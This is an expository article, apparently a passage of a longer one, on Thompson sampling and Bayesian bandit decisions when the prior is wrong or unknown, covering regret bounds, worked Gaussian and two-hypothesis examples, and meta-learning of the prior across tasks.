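# Bayesian Sequential Decisions with an Unknown Prior

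## Deciding under a known prior, and what changes when the prior is unknown

Bayesian decision theory handles unknown quantities by assigning them probabilities. In a sequential problem, a decision-maker acts many times, observes something about the result each time, and revises the probabilities before acting again. The prior is the set of probabilities held before the first action. Most of the theory takes the prior as both given and correct, meaning that the unknown quantities are drawn from the distribution the decision-maker assumes. In practice, people often choose a prior by convention or from old data, and nobody can be sure it is correct. It then matters how much worse decisions are under a wrong prior, and whether experience can correct it.

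### The bandit problem

The simplest setting for these questions is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with an online shop. Customers arrive one at a time, the shop shows each of them one advertisement, and each either buys or leaves. Suppose the shop has ten advertisements for a new product, each with a fixed probability of leading to a purchase. For each customer, the shop can show the advertisement with the best record so far to earn money now, or try one it has shown only a few times, which might turn out to be better.

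Each customer is a *round*, and each advertisement is one of $K$ *actions*. A *task* is a run of $T$ rounds in which the unknown parameters $\theta$, here the list of ten purchase probabilities, stay fixed. When the shop launches another product with ten new advertisements, a new task begins with a new $\theta$. The *prior* is the distribution from which $\theta$ comes, or from which the shop assumes it comes. For example, most advertisements might sell to about one customer in a hundred, and almost none to more than one in twenty. As customers respond, the shop uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to the *posterior*. The rule multiplies the probability of each candidate $\theta$ by the probability of the observed response under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they total one.

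The shop never finds out how a customer would have responded to the nine advertisements it did not show. This is called *bandit feedback*, where the decision-maker sees only the reward of the chosen action. An investor who buys one share has *full feedback*, because they can look up the prices of all the others and see what the rejected actions would have earned.

Let $\mu_k(\theta)$ be the average reward of action $k$, and $A_t$ the action taken in round $t$. The *regret* for a fixed $\theta$ is the expected reward lost against always taking the best action:

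$$R_T(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_k \mu_k(\theta)-\mu_{A_t}(\theta)\Big].$$

*Bayes regret* is the average of $R_T(\theta)$ over parameters drawn from the true prior. An upper bound on regret that holds for every $\theta$ also holds for Bayes regret (*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2019). The converse is false, because a decision-maker can have low Bayes regret and still have very high regret for some $\theta$ to which the prior gives little weight.

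### Thompson sampling

Most of the results on unknown priors concern one algorithm, Thompson sampling, or close relatives of it. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw one set of parameters at random from the current posterior (in round one, from the prior).
2. Take the action that would be best if the drawn parameters were the true ones.
3. Observe the reward.
4. Update the posterior by Bayes' rule and start again.

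Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials, but it stayed obscure for the rest of the century, according to *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025). Interest returned after experiments published in 2010 and 2011 showed that it beat the standard methods.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three actions, each with a uniform prior on its success probability. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 trials, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy decision-maker, who always takes the action with the highest estimate, picks the first and will probably never try another. Thompson sampling picks each action with the posterior probability that it is the best, which is about 0.82 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.18 for the third. It therefore keeps trying the third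 action, which might turn out to be the best, and almost never tries the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

The greedy rule can get stuck on the worst action. Russo and colleagues simulated the greedy rule and Thompson sampling on three actions with success probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the worst action succeeds on its first couple of trials, its estimate rises above the 0.5 that the uniform prior assigns to the untried actions. The estimate then settles near 0.7, so the greedy rule never tries anything else. Thompson sampling had nearly always found the best action by round 1,000.

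### How much regret to expect when the prior is right

For rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, bounded the Bayes regret of Thompson sampling by a constant times $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ for every prior. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, removed the logarithm, giving a bound of $14\sqrt{KT}$. The order $\sqrt{KT}$ is the best possible in general, because for some priors every algorithm has Bayes regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. Quadrupling the number of customers $T$ only doubles the bound, so the average loss per customer shrinks towards zero.

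The constant 14 makes the bound useful only when $T$ is large. Regret can never exceed $T$, and $14\sqrt{KT}$ is smaller than $T$ only when $T$ is greater than $196K$. With ten advertisements, the bound is uninformative for the first 1,960 customers.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, derived a bound that is more useful at realistic sizes and that also depends on the prior. Their argument compares, in each round, the expected loss with the information gained about which action is best. Call the squared loss divided by the information gain $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ is never large, the algorithm can lose a lot in a round only when it learns a lot in that round. But the total amount to learn is limited: it cannot exceed the entropy $H$ of the best action under the prior, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the best action is certain and $\log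 K$ when all $K$ actions are equally likely to be best. Adding up the rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{Bayes regret}\le\sqrt{\Gamma_{\max}\,H\,T}.$$

$\Gamma$ is at most $K/2$ under bandit feedback and at most $1/2$ under full feedback, so the bounds are $\sqrt{KHT/2}$ and $\sqrt{HT/2}$ respectively. Seeing only the chosen action's reward makes the bound larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$, which is a little over three for the shop.

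With ten equally promising advertisements and 1,000 customers, the bandit bound is about 107 lost sales. If the prior puts probability 0.99 on one particular advertisement being the best and spreads the rest evenly, the bound falls to about 20. The difference indicates how much a good prior helps, although it compares upper bounds rather than actual losses.

*Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) studies rewards that depend linearly on $d$ unknown parameters with a normal prior. Its regret bound for Thompson sampling has two terms. The first grows with the spread of the prior and is incurred only once, from initially exploring all $d$ dimensions. The second is of order $d\sqrt T$ and hardly depends on the prior. The second term dominates in long tasks, so knowing the right prior matters most in short ones.

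All of these results need the prior to be correct. Bubeck and Liu's proof starts from the fact that, given everything observed so far, the parameters Thompson sampling draws have the same distribution as the true parameters. This is false if the prior is wrong. The more recent *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) bounds regret by $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms for a method that chooses among several learning algorithms, and it too assumes a correct prior. Liu and Li (2015) note in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* that the guarantee can be empty. If the prior puts all its weight on a single $\theta$, Bayes regret is zero by definition, even if that $\theta$ is wrong.

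### One Gaussian update, done twice

Normal distributions make the effect of a wrong prior easy to compute. Let an action have unknown average reward $\theta$ with prior $\mathcal N(m,v)$, a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$, and let each observed reward equal $\theta$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After one observed reward $x$ the posterior is again normal, with

$$\text{variance}=\Big(\frac1v+\frac1{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \text{mean}=\text{variance}\times\Big(\frac mv+\frac x{\sigma^2}\Big).$$

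The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observation, and the weight on each is one over its variance. (Peleg, Pearl and Meir (2022), in *Metalearning Linear Bandits by Prior Update*, use the version of this formula for $d$ parameters.)

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the observed reward is 1. Under the prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$, the prior mean and the observation have equal weight, so the posterior mean is 0.5. Under the prior $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$, the prior mean has 100 times the weight of the observation, so the posterior mean is $1/101$, or about 0.01. The narrow prior has the same effect as a hundred earlier rewards averaging zero. If the true average reward is 1, it takes about a hundred real observations to raise the estimate to 0.5.

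A hundred observations would be tolerable under full feedback, where they take a hundred rounds, but under bandit feedback they may never arrive. Suppose there is a second action whose average reward the decision-maker knows to be 0.5. Thompson sampling tries the uncertain action only when the value drawn for it exceeds 0.5. In the first round, the probability of this is 31% under the prior $\mathcal N(0,1)$, but only about one in 3.5 million under $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$, because 0.5 is then five standard deviations above the mean. If the uncertain action's true average is 1, the decision-maker loses an average of 0.5 per round until it tries that action. If the first trial then returns a reward of 1, the probability of trying the action again in the next round rises only to about one in 2.4 million.

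A narrow wrong prior shrinks the effect of each observation and also keeps the agent from taking the action that would produce observations. A narrow prior is harmless if it is correct. If $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$ were the true prior, an average reward of 1 would practically never occur, and ignoring the action would be the right policy.

A prior can also be too wide. Russo and colleagues simulated three advertisements whose click rates came from distributions with means of about 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Thompson sampling had higher regret with a uniform prior on each rate than with the correct priors, because it started with an expected click rate of 50% and had to correct this estimate for each advertisement. It did correct them, because every trial provided useful data.

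This asymmetry also appears in a general bound from Russo and Van Roy's 2013 paper. If the true prior is $P_*$ but the decision-maker acts on $P$, the Bayes regret is at most what it would be if $P$ were correct, multiplied by the largest ratio of the density of $P_*$ to the density of $P$. In the two-action example, if the truth is $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$ and the assumption is $\mathcal N(0,1)$, this ratio is at most 10. If the truth and the assumption are swapped, the ratio is unbounded because the narrow density vanishes much faster in the tails, and the bound gives no guarantee.

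Liu and Li prove that the damage is large in a case with two actions and two hypotheses, which an infinite upper bound alone does not establish. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) shows that a confidently wrong prior forces a minimum amount of exploration, which grows with the logarithm of the prior's confidence.

### Not knowing the parameters and not knowing the prior

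Now suppose a decision-maker faces $N$ tasks in sequence, whose parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ are drawn independently from the same true prior $P_*$. In the shop example, the shop launches $N$ products. Peleg and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge the decision-maker could have.

An oracle that knows the parameters of every task takes the best action in every round and has zero regret. A decision-maker who knows only the prior must learn $\theta_n$ afresh within each task, but has nothing to learn from one task to the next. In practice, the decision-maker usually knows neither, and must learn $\theta_n$ within each task and the prior across tasks.

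The regret splits along the same lines. Fix an algorithm, say Thompson sampling. Let $A_t$ be its action in round $t$ when it starts from the assumed prior $P$, and $A_t^*$ its action when it starts from the true prior $P_*$. Write $B_T(P)$ for its Bayes regret over one task when it assumes $P$. By definition,

$$B_T(P)=\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\max_k\mu_k(\theta)-\mu_{A_t}(\theta)\Big].$$

Subtract and add the reward of the version that knows the prior, $\mu_{A_t^*}(\theta)$, inside the sum:

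$$B_T(P)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\max_k\mu_k(\theta)-\mu_{A_t^*}(\theta)\Big]}_{\text{cost of not knowing the parameters}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\mu_{A_t^*}(\theta)-\mu_{A_t}(\theta)\Big]}_{\text{cost of not knowing the prior}}.$$

The regret from not knowing the parameters is $B_T(P_*)$, the known-prior regret that the bounds above describe. Not knowing the prior adds $B_T(P)-B_T(P_*)$, which Peleg and colleagues call relative regret and other papers call meta regret.

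This follows from the definitions and holds for any algorithm that takes a prior as input. The loss from a wrong prior can be negative, because it is measured against the *same* algorithm given the true prior, not against the best possible algorithm. In the two-action example, suppose the true prior for the uncertain action is $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and the task lasts a single round. Exploration then has no value, so the best choice is the action worth 0.5. Thompson sampling with the true prior chooses the uncertain action 31% of the time, which lowers its expected reward by about 0.15. With the wrong prior $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$ it almost never chooses that action, so its expected reward is higher. This can happen because Thompson sampling is not optimal; using a wrong prior could not improve on a policy that is optimal for the true prior.

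The two losses accumulate very differently over $N$ tasks. The task parameters are independent draws from $P_*$, so for someone who knows $P_*$ exactly, the records of the first $n-1$ tasks add no information about $\theta_n$, and task 500 is as hard as task 1. The total loss from not knowing the parameters is therefore $N\times B_T(P_*)$.

Bubeck and Liu's lower bound shows that, for the hardest priors, even an ideal learner loses at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$ per task. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, that is 5 per task, or 5,000 over a thousand tasks. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) covers a much wider range of priors, but it counts mistakes (rounds in which the learner does not choose the best action) instead of lost reward. It proves that, when the prior is known and the actions are independent under it, Thompson sampling makes on average at most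 twice as many mistakes as any other policy, so even the best policy makes at least half as many as Thompson sampling. Most of the literature measures regret against the oracle, which no learner can match while the best action remains uncertain.

The extra regret from not knowing the prior also grows in proportion to $N$ if the decision-maker starts every task from the same wrong $P$. They can avoid this growth by using each task as evidence about $P_*$, so that they can start each new task from a better prior than the last. One method is to place a probability distribution on the prior (a hyperprior) and update it after each task. Another is to estimate the prior from past tasks and then use the estimate as if it were known (empirical Bayes). If either method works, the average extra regret per task shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate, and the regret per task approaches $B_T(P_*)$.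 Learning the prior cannot reduce regret further, because each new $\theta_n$ is unknown even when the prior is known perfectly.

Bandit feedback also makes the prior harder to learn. The decision-maker never sees $\theta_n$, even after task $n$ ends. They see only noisy rewards from the actions the algorithm took, and the assumed prior influenced those actions. A decision-maker who starts every 1,000-round task with the prior $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$ for the uncertain action should expect to try it about once in 3,500 tasks. Until they try it, the data contain no evidence that the prior is wrong.

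## Two actions and two hypotheses: what a wrong prior costs

The smallest problem in which a prior can be wrong has two actions and two candidate models. One of the models is true, and the decision-maker knows exactly what each predicts. The prior is a single number, the probability $p$ that the decision-maker initially gives the true model. Liu and Li worked out how Thompson sampling behaves in this problem. Regret in this section means $R_T(\theta)$ with $\theta$ fixed at the true model. Thompson sampling would have no regret if its prior put all its weight on that model, so all the regret here comes from not knowing the prior.

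### An uninformative action

Suppose every reward is 0 or 1. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ under the true model and $1/2-\Delta$ under the false one. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ under both. For example, a shop might have an old advertisement with a known sales rate and a new one that is either somewhat better or somewhat worse.

If someone believes the false model, they take action 2. Both models predict the same rewards for action 2, so taking it leaves the posterior unchanged.

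Let $p=0.01$ and $\Delta=0.1$. The prior odds are then 99 to 1 against the true model. Each success of action 1 multiplies the odds on the true model by $0.6/0.4=1.5$, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Under full feedback, every round reveals action 1's result, so the log odds rise by an average of $0.2\times\ln 1.5\approx0.081$ per round. They must rise by $\ln 99\approx4.6$ to offset the prior, which takes roughly 57 rounds on average. With a loss of at most 0.1 per round, the total loss over those rounds is less than 6.

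Under bandit feedback, Thompson sampling takes action 1 only when it draws the true model, which has probability 0.01 in the first round. If it draws the false model, the posterior does not change, so the probability is still 0.01 in the second round. The decision-maker needs about 57 informative observations, and the first takes about 100 rounds on average. Later ones come faster if the early ones are favourable. If evidence arrived at exactly its average rate, the odds would become even after about 1,300 rounds, with a total loss of about 126. Both settings require the same amount of evidence, but collecting it takes more than twenty times as long under bandit feedback.

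### The bounds

For two actions and two models, Liu and Li prove that

$$R_T\le 1490\,s\sqrt{\frac Tp}\quad\text{for every }p,\qquad R_T\le 14560\,s^4\sqrt{(1-p)T}\quad\text{for }p\ge 1-\frac{1}{8s^2}.$$

The number $s>1$ comes from a smoothness assumption that no reward is more than $s$ times as likely under one model as under the other. A single observation then changes the posterior probability of either model by a factor of at most $s$. In the example, $s$ is 1.5. The assumption fails for normally distributed rewards with different means, because the ratio of the two densities is unbounded. Liu and Li suspect that the dependence on $s$ is an artefact of their proof.

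The lower bounds hold without smoothness. If $p\le1/2$ and $T\ge1/p$, there is a $\Delta$ for which Thompson sampling has regret of at least $\sqrt{T/p}/(168\sqrt2)$ in the problem above. For a good prior, the corresponding lower bound is $\sqrt{(1-p)T}/(10\sqrt2)$.

These bounds match only in how they scale with $T$ and $p$. The constants for a poor prior differ by a factor of more than 350,000. With $p=0.01$ and $s=1.5$, the upper bound drops below the trivial bound $T$ only after about 500 million rounds. Simulations are better evidence that the scaling holds at ordinary task lengths. Liu and Li ran tasks of 10,000 rounds with $\Delta=0.05$, averaging 2,000 runs for each prior. For values of $p$ between 0.001 and 0.1, regret was nearly linear in $\sqrt{1/p}$.

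Regret grows only with $\sqrt{1/p}$, even though the first informative observation takes $1/p$ rounds, because a larger $\Delta$ makes each mistake worse but also makes each observation more informative. For small $\Delta$, one trial of action 1 adds about $8\Delta^2$ to the log odds on average. Trials occur in a fraction $p$ of the rounds at first, so the odds take about $1/(8p\Delta^2)$ rounds to grow by a factor of $e$. Liu and Li choose $\Delta=1/\sqrt{8pT}$, which makes this time equal to $T$. The task then ends when the decision-maker has barely begun to learn, and the loss is close to $\Delta T=\sqrt{T/(8p)}$. With a larger $\Delta$ the decision-maker would discover the truth sooner, and with a smaller one the mistakes would matter less.

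Under full feedback, the same reasoning gives a far smaller loss because every round is informative. The log odds make up their deficit of about $\ln(1/p)$ in $\ln(1/p)/(8\Delta^2)$ rounds, and the loss at the worst $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{T\ln(1/p)/8}$. This agrees with a general 2005 result by Hutter and Poland, which *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) cites for comparison. If the prior gives the true hypothesis a probability of one in a million, then, ignoring constants, the factor multiplying $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 under bandit feedback and 3.7 under full feedback.

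### The inverse posterior is a martingale

The posterior probability of the true model before round $t$ is $\pi_t$, so $\pi_1=p$. The proofs of the upper bounds rely on a lemma that $1/\pi_t$ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value.

To prove it, suppose Thompson sampling takes action $a$ and sees reward $x$. Let $f_a(x)$ be the probability of that reward under the true model and $g_a(x)$ its probability under the false one. Inverting Bayes' rule gives

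$$\frac{1}{\pi_{t+1}}=1+\Big(\frac1{\pi_t}-1\Big)\frac{g_a(x)}{f_a(x)}.$$

The reward really comes from $f_a$, so the expected value of the ratio is

$$\sum_x f_a(x)\,\frac{g_a(x)}{f_a(x)}=\sum_x g_a(x)=1,$$

and the expected value of $1/\pi_{t+1}$ is $1/\pi_t$. This holds for either action, and so for any rule of choosing between them. (The sum equals 1 only if every reward that is possible under the false model is also possible under the true one, which smoothness guarantees.) With more than two models, $g_a$ becomes the average of the false models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and the proof still works.

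In the example, $1/\pi$ starts at 100. It falls to 67 if the first trial of action 1 succeeds and rises to 149.5 if it fails, so its average after the trial is still $0.6\times67+0.4\times149.5=100$. Since $1/\pi$ is also the expected number of rounds until the next trial of action 1, the wait for each further trial would average 100 rounds if the task never ended, however many trials had already taken place. Most runs have much shorter waits, but a few runs in which action 1 begins with a string of failures have waits long enough to keep the average at 100.

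The posterior itself rises on average, here from 0.0100 to about 0.0116 after one trial. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) proves this for Bayesian updating in general. According to *The extended Ville's inequality for nonintegrable nonnegative supermartingales* (2023), statisticians use the same martingale in the form $p/\pi_t$ and call it the prior-posterior ratio.

The lemma yields the upper bound by limiting how often early bad luck pushes the posterior far below an already poor prior. Let $q$ be the probability that the posterior falls to a low threshold $B<p$ before it rises to $1.5p$. If it falls to $B$, $1/\pi$ is at least $1/B$, but the expected value of $1/\pi$ over all outcomes is still $1/p$. Hence $q/B\le1/p$, or $q\le B/p$. In the example, the probability of falling from 0.01 to 0.001 is at most 10%.

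While the posterior stays between $B$ and $1.5p$, Thompson sampling tries both actions often enough for the logarithm of the posterior to rise by at least $B\Delta^2/16$ per round on average. The posterior therefore leaves the interval after a number of rounds of order $1/(B\Delta^2)$, which adds regret of about $1/(B\Delta)$. If it leaves at the bottom, Liu and Li assume the largest possible loss, $\Delta T$, which adds at most $\Delta TB/p$ to the expected regret. Setting $B=\sqrt{p/T}/\Delta$ makes both terms of order $\sqrt{T/p}$. If the posterior leaves at the top, the argument starts again from a prior 1.5 times as large. The regret bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2/3}$ each time, so the sum has the same order as the first term. A separate argument covers posteriors above one third and adds a term of order $\sqrt T$.

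### The trade-off in a confident prior

The lower bound for a good prior comes from the same problem with the other model true. Let $w$ be the prior weight on the model in which action 1 is better. If action 1 is worse, Thompson sampling still tries it with probability $w$ at first and loses $\Delta$ each time. These trials are also the only source of evidence against this model, so its posterior probability falls slowly. With Liu and Li's choice of $\Delta$, that probability stays above $w/5$ on average for the whole task.

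The decision-maker thus has regret of order $\sqrt{wT}$ if action 1 is worse and $\sqrt{T/w}$ if it is better. With the constants left out, a task of 10,000 rounds gives:

| Prior weight $w$ on "action 1 is better" | Regret if action 1 is worse | Regret if action 1 is better | Bayes regret if the prior is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 141 | 106 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 316 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 | 20 |
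| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 2 |

A more confident prior lowers the average regret if it is wrong only as often as its probabilities imply. If it is wrong more often, the third column accounts for most of the average. A shop that gives new advertisements a 1% chance of being better, when half of them are, would have an average regret of about 505 on this scale, compared with 106 with the correct prior.

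The two regrets in each row multiply to $T$, and no other algorithm could do much better. Lattimore proves that if the worst-case regret is $B$ when one action is best, it is at least of order $KT/B$ when some other action is best. For two actions, the proof uses the same pair of models with normal noise, so the limit applies even to a decision-maker who knows both candidates. Keeping regret constant when a favoured action is best therefore makes regret proportional to $T$ when another is best, whereas under full feedback the extra regret is small.

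Thompson sampling also performs well here with a correct prior. Every mistake in this problem adds exactly $\Delta$ to the regret, so Sellke and Valiant's bound on Thompson sampling's mistakes, at most twice the best policy's, also applies to its Bayes regret.

### More models, more actions and no true model

Only the lower bounds of Liu and Li carry over to two actions and any countable number of models. They carry over because all the false models could make the same predictions. The best general upper bound Liu and Li had came from dividing a bound on Bayes regret by $p$, since the true model contributes at least $p$ times its own regret to the average. Dividing Bubeck and Liu's bound this way gives $14\sqrt{KT}/p$, which grows in proportion to $1/p$ instead of $\sqrt{1/p}$. Liu and Li conjecture that $\sqrt{1/p}$ is the right rate, and their simulations with five models support this.

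Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version with $M$ models and a uniform prior. One action has reward 0.5 under every model. The other has reward 1 under the true model and at most 0.4 under the rest. Thompson sampling gets no information about which model is true until it draws the true one, and the probability that this never happens in $T$ rounds is $(1-1/M)^T$. With 100 models and 100 rounds, that probability is 37%, so the expected regret is at least 18 out of a possible 50. The seemingly cautious uniform prior gives 99% of its weight to models in which the better action has the lower reward.

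Zhang's remedy gives extra posterior weight to models that predict a high best reward. The regret is then at most $4\sqrt{(K+2)T\ln M}$ for $K$ actions, so the bound depends on the prior weight on the truth, $1/M$, only through its logarithm. Lattimore's theorem implies that an algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$ when a confident prior is wrong cannot also achieve regret of order $\sqrt{(1-p)T}$ when the prior is right.

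Structured models need a different measure of how good a prior is. When parameters are continuous, the prior probability of the exact truth is zero and $\sqrt{T/p}$ is infinite, yet Thompson sampling often does well because models close to the truth predict nearly the same rewards. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2026) therefore uses $w$, the total prior weight on models whose predictions are within $1/T$ of the truth. For rewards that are linear in $d$ parameters, with a uniform prior on a ball of radius 1, $\ln(1/w)$ is at most $d\ln(2T)$. With ten parameters and 1,000 rounds, this limit is 76, although $w$ may be as small as $10^{-33}$. The paper's regret bound for Zhang's method is of order $d\sqrt T\log(2T)+\sqrt T\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whereas Zhang bounded only the expected regret.

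All of these guarantees assume that one of the candidate models is true or very nearly true. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies Thompson sampling with two actions and two models that are both false. In its example, a firm chooses between a high price, which is better under a strong-demand model, and a low price, which is better under a weak-demand model. Suppose customers react to price more strongly than either model predicts. At the high price, sales can then fall below both predictions, which favours the weak-demand model and so the low price. At the low price, sales exceed both predictions, which favours the strong-demand model and so the high price. The firm switches between the two prices forever. If customers react less strongly than either model predicts, the firm eventually settles on one price, but chance in the early sales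 can decide which. If it settles on the wrong one, regret grows in proportion to $T$, as it does when the firm keeps switching, and more data do not correct the mistake.

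## Short tasks: how an error in the prior grows with the number of rounds

Liu and Li's results concern a prior that may be badly wrong, in a task long enough for evidence to correct it. When a decision-maker has estimated the prior from earlier tasks, it is often only slightly wrong, but the new task may end after ten rounds. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) prove a bound for this case in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*.

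They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the assumed prior $P$ and the true prior $P_*$ are $\varepsilon$ apart, and the average rewards of the best and worst actions never differ by more than $B$. Then, for Thompson sampling,

$$\text{cost of not knowing the prior}\le 2T^2\varepsilon B.$$

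This holds for any two priors, however many actions there are and however their rewards depend on one another.

If $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probabilities of any event under the two priors differ by at most one percentage point. In a task of 10 rounds, the bound is then $2B$, a fifth of the largest possible loss, $10B$. In a task of 100 rounds, the bound is $200B$, twice the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative. In general, the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon<1/(2T)$, which for $\varepsilon=0.01$ means fewer than 50 rounds.

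The bound is also useless for large errors. The priors $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal N(0,0.01)$ from the earlier example are about 0.80 apart, too far for the bound to help even in a single round.

In a short task, a Bayesian algorithm with a wrong prior may run out of rounds before it finds the best action. This can happen even if the prior has a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability on the actual parameters, which is usually considered sufficient because the algorithm should find the best action given enough rounds. In the two-model example with a prior probability of 1% on the true model, Thompson sampling has a 90% chance of never trying the informative action in a ten-round task. As an example of a short task, Simchowitz and colleagues describe a news site that recommends articles to a new visitor, who may leave after seeing a few.

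### Where the square of T comes from

The proof compares two copies of Thompson sampling on the same task, one starting from $P_*$ and the other from $P$. By a standard result, two distributions at total variation distance $\delta$ can be sampled jointly so that the two draws differ with probability exactly $\delta$. The priors are $\varepsilon$ apart in the first round, so the copies can draw the same parameters, and take the same action, with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If they take the same action, they receive the same reward and enter the second round with the same history.

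From then on they draw from posteriors, which can be much further apart than the priors were. Suppose the true prior gives 1% to a hypothesis that the assumed prior rules out. A run of favourable rewards might raise the correct posterior on that hypothesis to 50%, while the assumed posterior stays at zero. But such runs are rare, because under the correct prior, the average posterior probability of a hypothesis equals its prior probability. The average gap in this example therefore stays at 1%.

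In general the average gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. Let $h$ be a history of actions and rewards, and let $\rho_*(h)$ and $\rho(h)$ be its probabilities under the two priors when the same algorithm chooses the actions. Given the parameters, the probability of $h$ does not depend on the prior. The joint distributions of parameters and history are therefore exactly as far apart as the priors, and $\rho_*$ and $\rho$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Writing $\mathrm{TV}$ for total variation distance, the triangle inequality gives

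$$\sum_h\rho_*(h)\,\mathrm{TV}\big(P_*(\cdot|h),P(\cdot|h)\big)\le\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}\big(\rho_*P_*(\cdot|h),\,\rho P(\cdot|h)\big)}_{=\,\varepsilon}+\underbrace{\mathrm{TV}\big(\rho P(\cdot|h),\,\rho_*P(\cdot|h)\big)}_{\le\,\varepsilon}.$$

The first term on the right compares the two joint distributions. The second compares two distributions that share the assumed posterior and differ only in how often each history occurs.

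So in each round the copies separate for the first time with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, and over $T$ rounds the probability that they separate at all is at most $2T\varepsilon$. If they do separate, the loss is at most $B$ in each round, or $BT$ over the whole task. Multiplying the two gives the bound $2BT^2\varepsilon$. It is quadratic in $T$ because a longer task has more rounds in which the copies can separate and more rounds in which a separation can cause loss.

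The last step is slightly loose, because copies that separate in round $t$ can differ only in the $T-t+1$ rounds that remain. Counting only those rounds gives a bound of $T(T+1)\varepsilon B$, which is about half as large but still quadratic in $T$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$ this is $101B$, still just above the largest possible loss.

For some priors the gap cannot grow. Simchowitz and colleagues analyze normal priors with the same variance and different means. Each observation of an action pulls the two posterior means together faster than it narrows the posteriors. With prior and noise variances of 1, three observations reduce the difference in means to a quarter of its original size and the standard deviation to half, so the posteriors overlap more than the priors did.

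Normal priors raise a different problem, since their average rewards have no finite range $B$. If each action's prior has standard deviation $\tau$ and the highest and lowest prior means are $D$ apart, then for $2T\varepsilon\le1$ the proof replaces $B$ by

$$D+\tau\Big(8+5\sqrt{\log\frac{K^2}{2T\varepsilon}}\Big).$$

Because of its constants, the bound can be uninformative even when $\varepsilon$ is small. For six independent standard normal actions, ten rounds and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 39, but taking the worst action instead of the best in every round would lose only about 25 on average. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is about 4.3, which is informative.

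### Algorithms other than Thompson sampling

The proof uses Thompson sampling only to show that a small gap between posteriors leads to a small gap between distributions over actions. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore define a wider class of algorithms. An algorithm is *n-Monte Carlo* if, after every possible history, posteriors $\delta$ apart lead to distributions over the next action at most $n\delta$ apart. For these algorithms, the bound becomes $2nT^2\varepsilon B$.

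Any rule that chooses its action using only $n$ independent posterior draws belongs to this class, because the probability that at least one draw differs is at most $n\delta$. Thompson sampling uses one draw, so $n=1$. A variant draws $k$ sets of parameters and takes the action with the highest value in any of them, so $n=k$.

The greedy rule is not in the class for any $n$, because when two actions have nearly equal estimates, an arbitrarily small change in the posterior can switch the rule from always taking one to always taking the other. Random draws smooth out this jump.

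A more complex algorithm in the class plans one step ahead. For each action, it draws parameters from the posterior, simulates a reward, updates the posterior as if the reward were real, and estimates how good the best action would then appear. It takes the action with the highest estimate. This approximates the knowledge gradient method. With $k_1$ simulated rewards per action and $k_2$ further draws after each, the algorithm is $n$-Monte Carlo for $n=Kk_1(2k_2+3)$.

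This $n$ is large in practice. Simchowitz and colleagues tested the method with 20 actions and $k_1=k_2=10$, so $n$ was 4,600. For the ten-round tasks in that test, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 1/92,000.

Yet looking ahead helped in the test. Four of the 16 task types made up 90% of tasks. Four of the actions could quickly reveal the type but were not the best for any type, so Thompson sampling never tried them. The look-ahead method with the correct prior started with a revealing action and earned much more than any version of Thompson sampling. With a uniform prior over types, which is 0.65 from the correct prior, it still started with a revealing action but no longer favoured the most useful one. The guarantee does not cover the gain from looking ahead or an error this large in the prior.

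### Problems in which the loss does grow with the square of T

The $T^2$ cannot be removed in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a problem with many ordinary actions, one with a reward near 1 and the rest with rewards near 0. There is also one special action. With probability $\varepsilon$ its reward is exactly 1, which makes it the best action. Otherwise its reward is near 0, and the exact value encodes which ordinary action is the good one. Rewards have no noise, so trying the special action once is enough to read the code.

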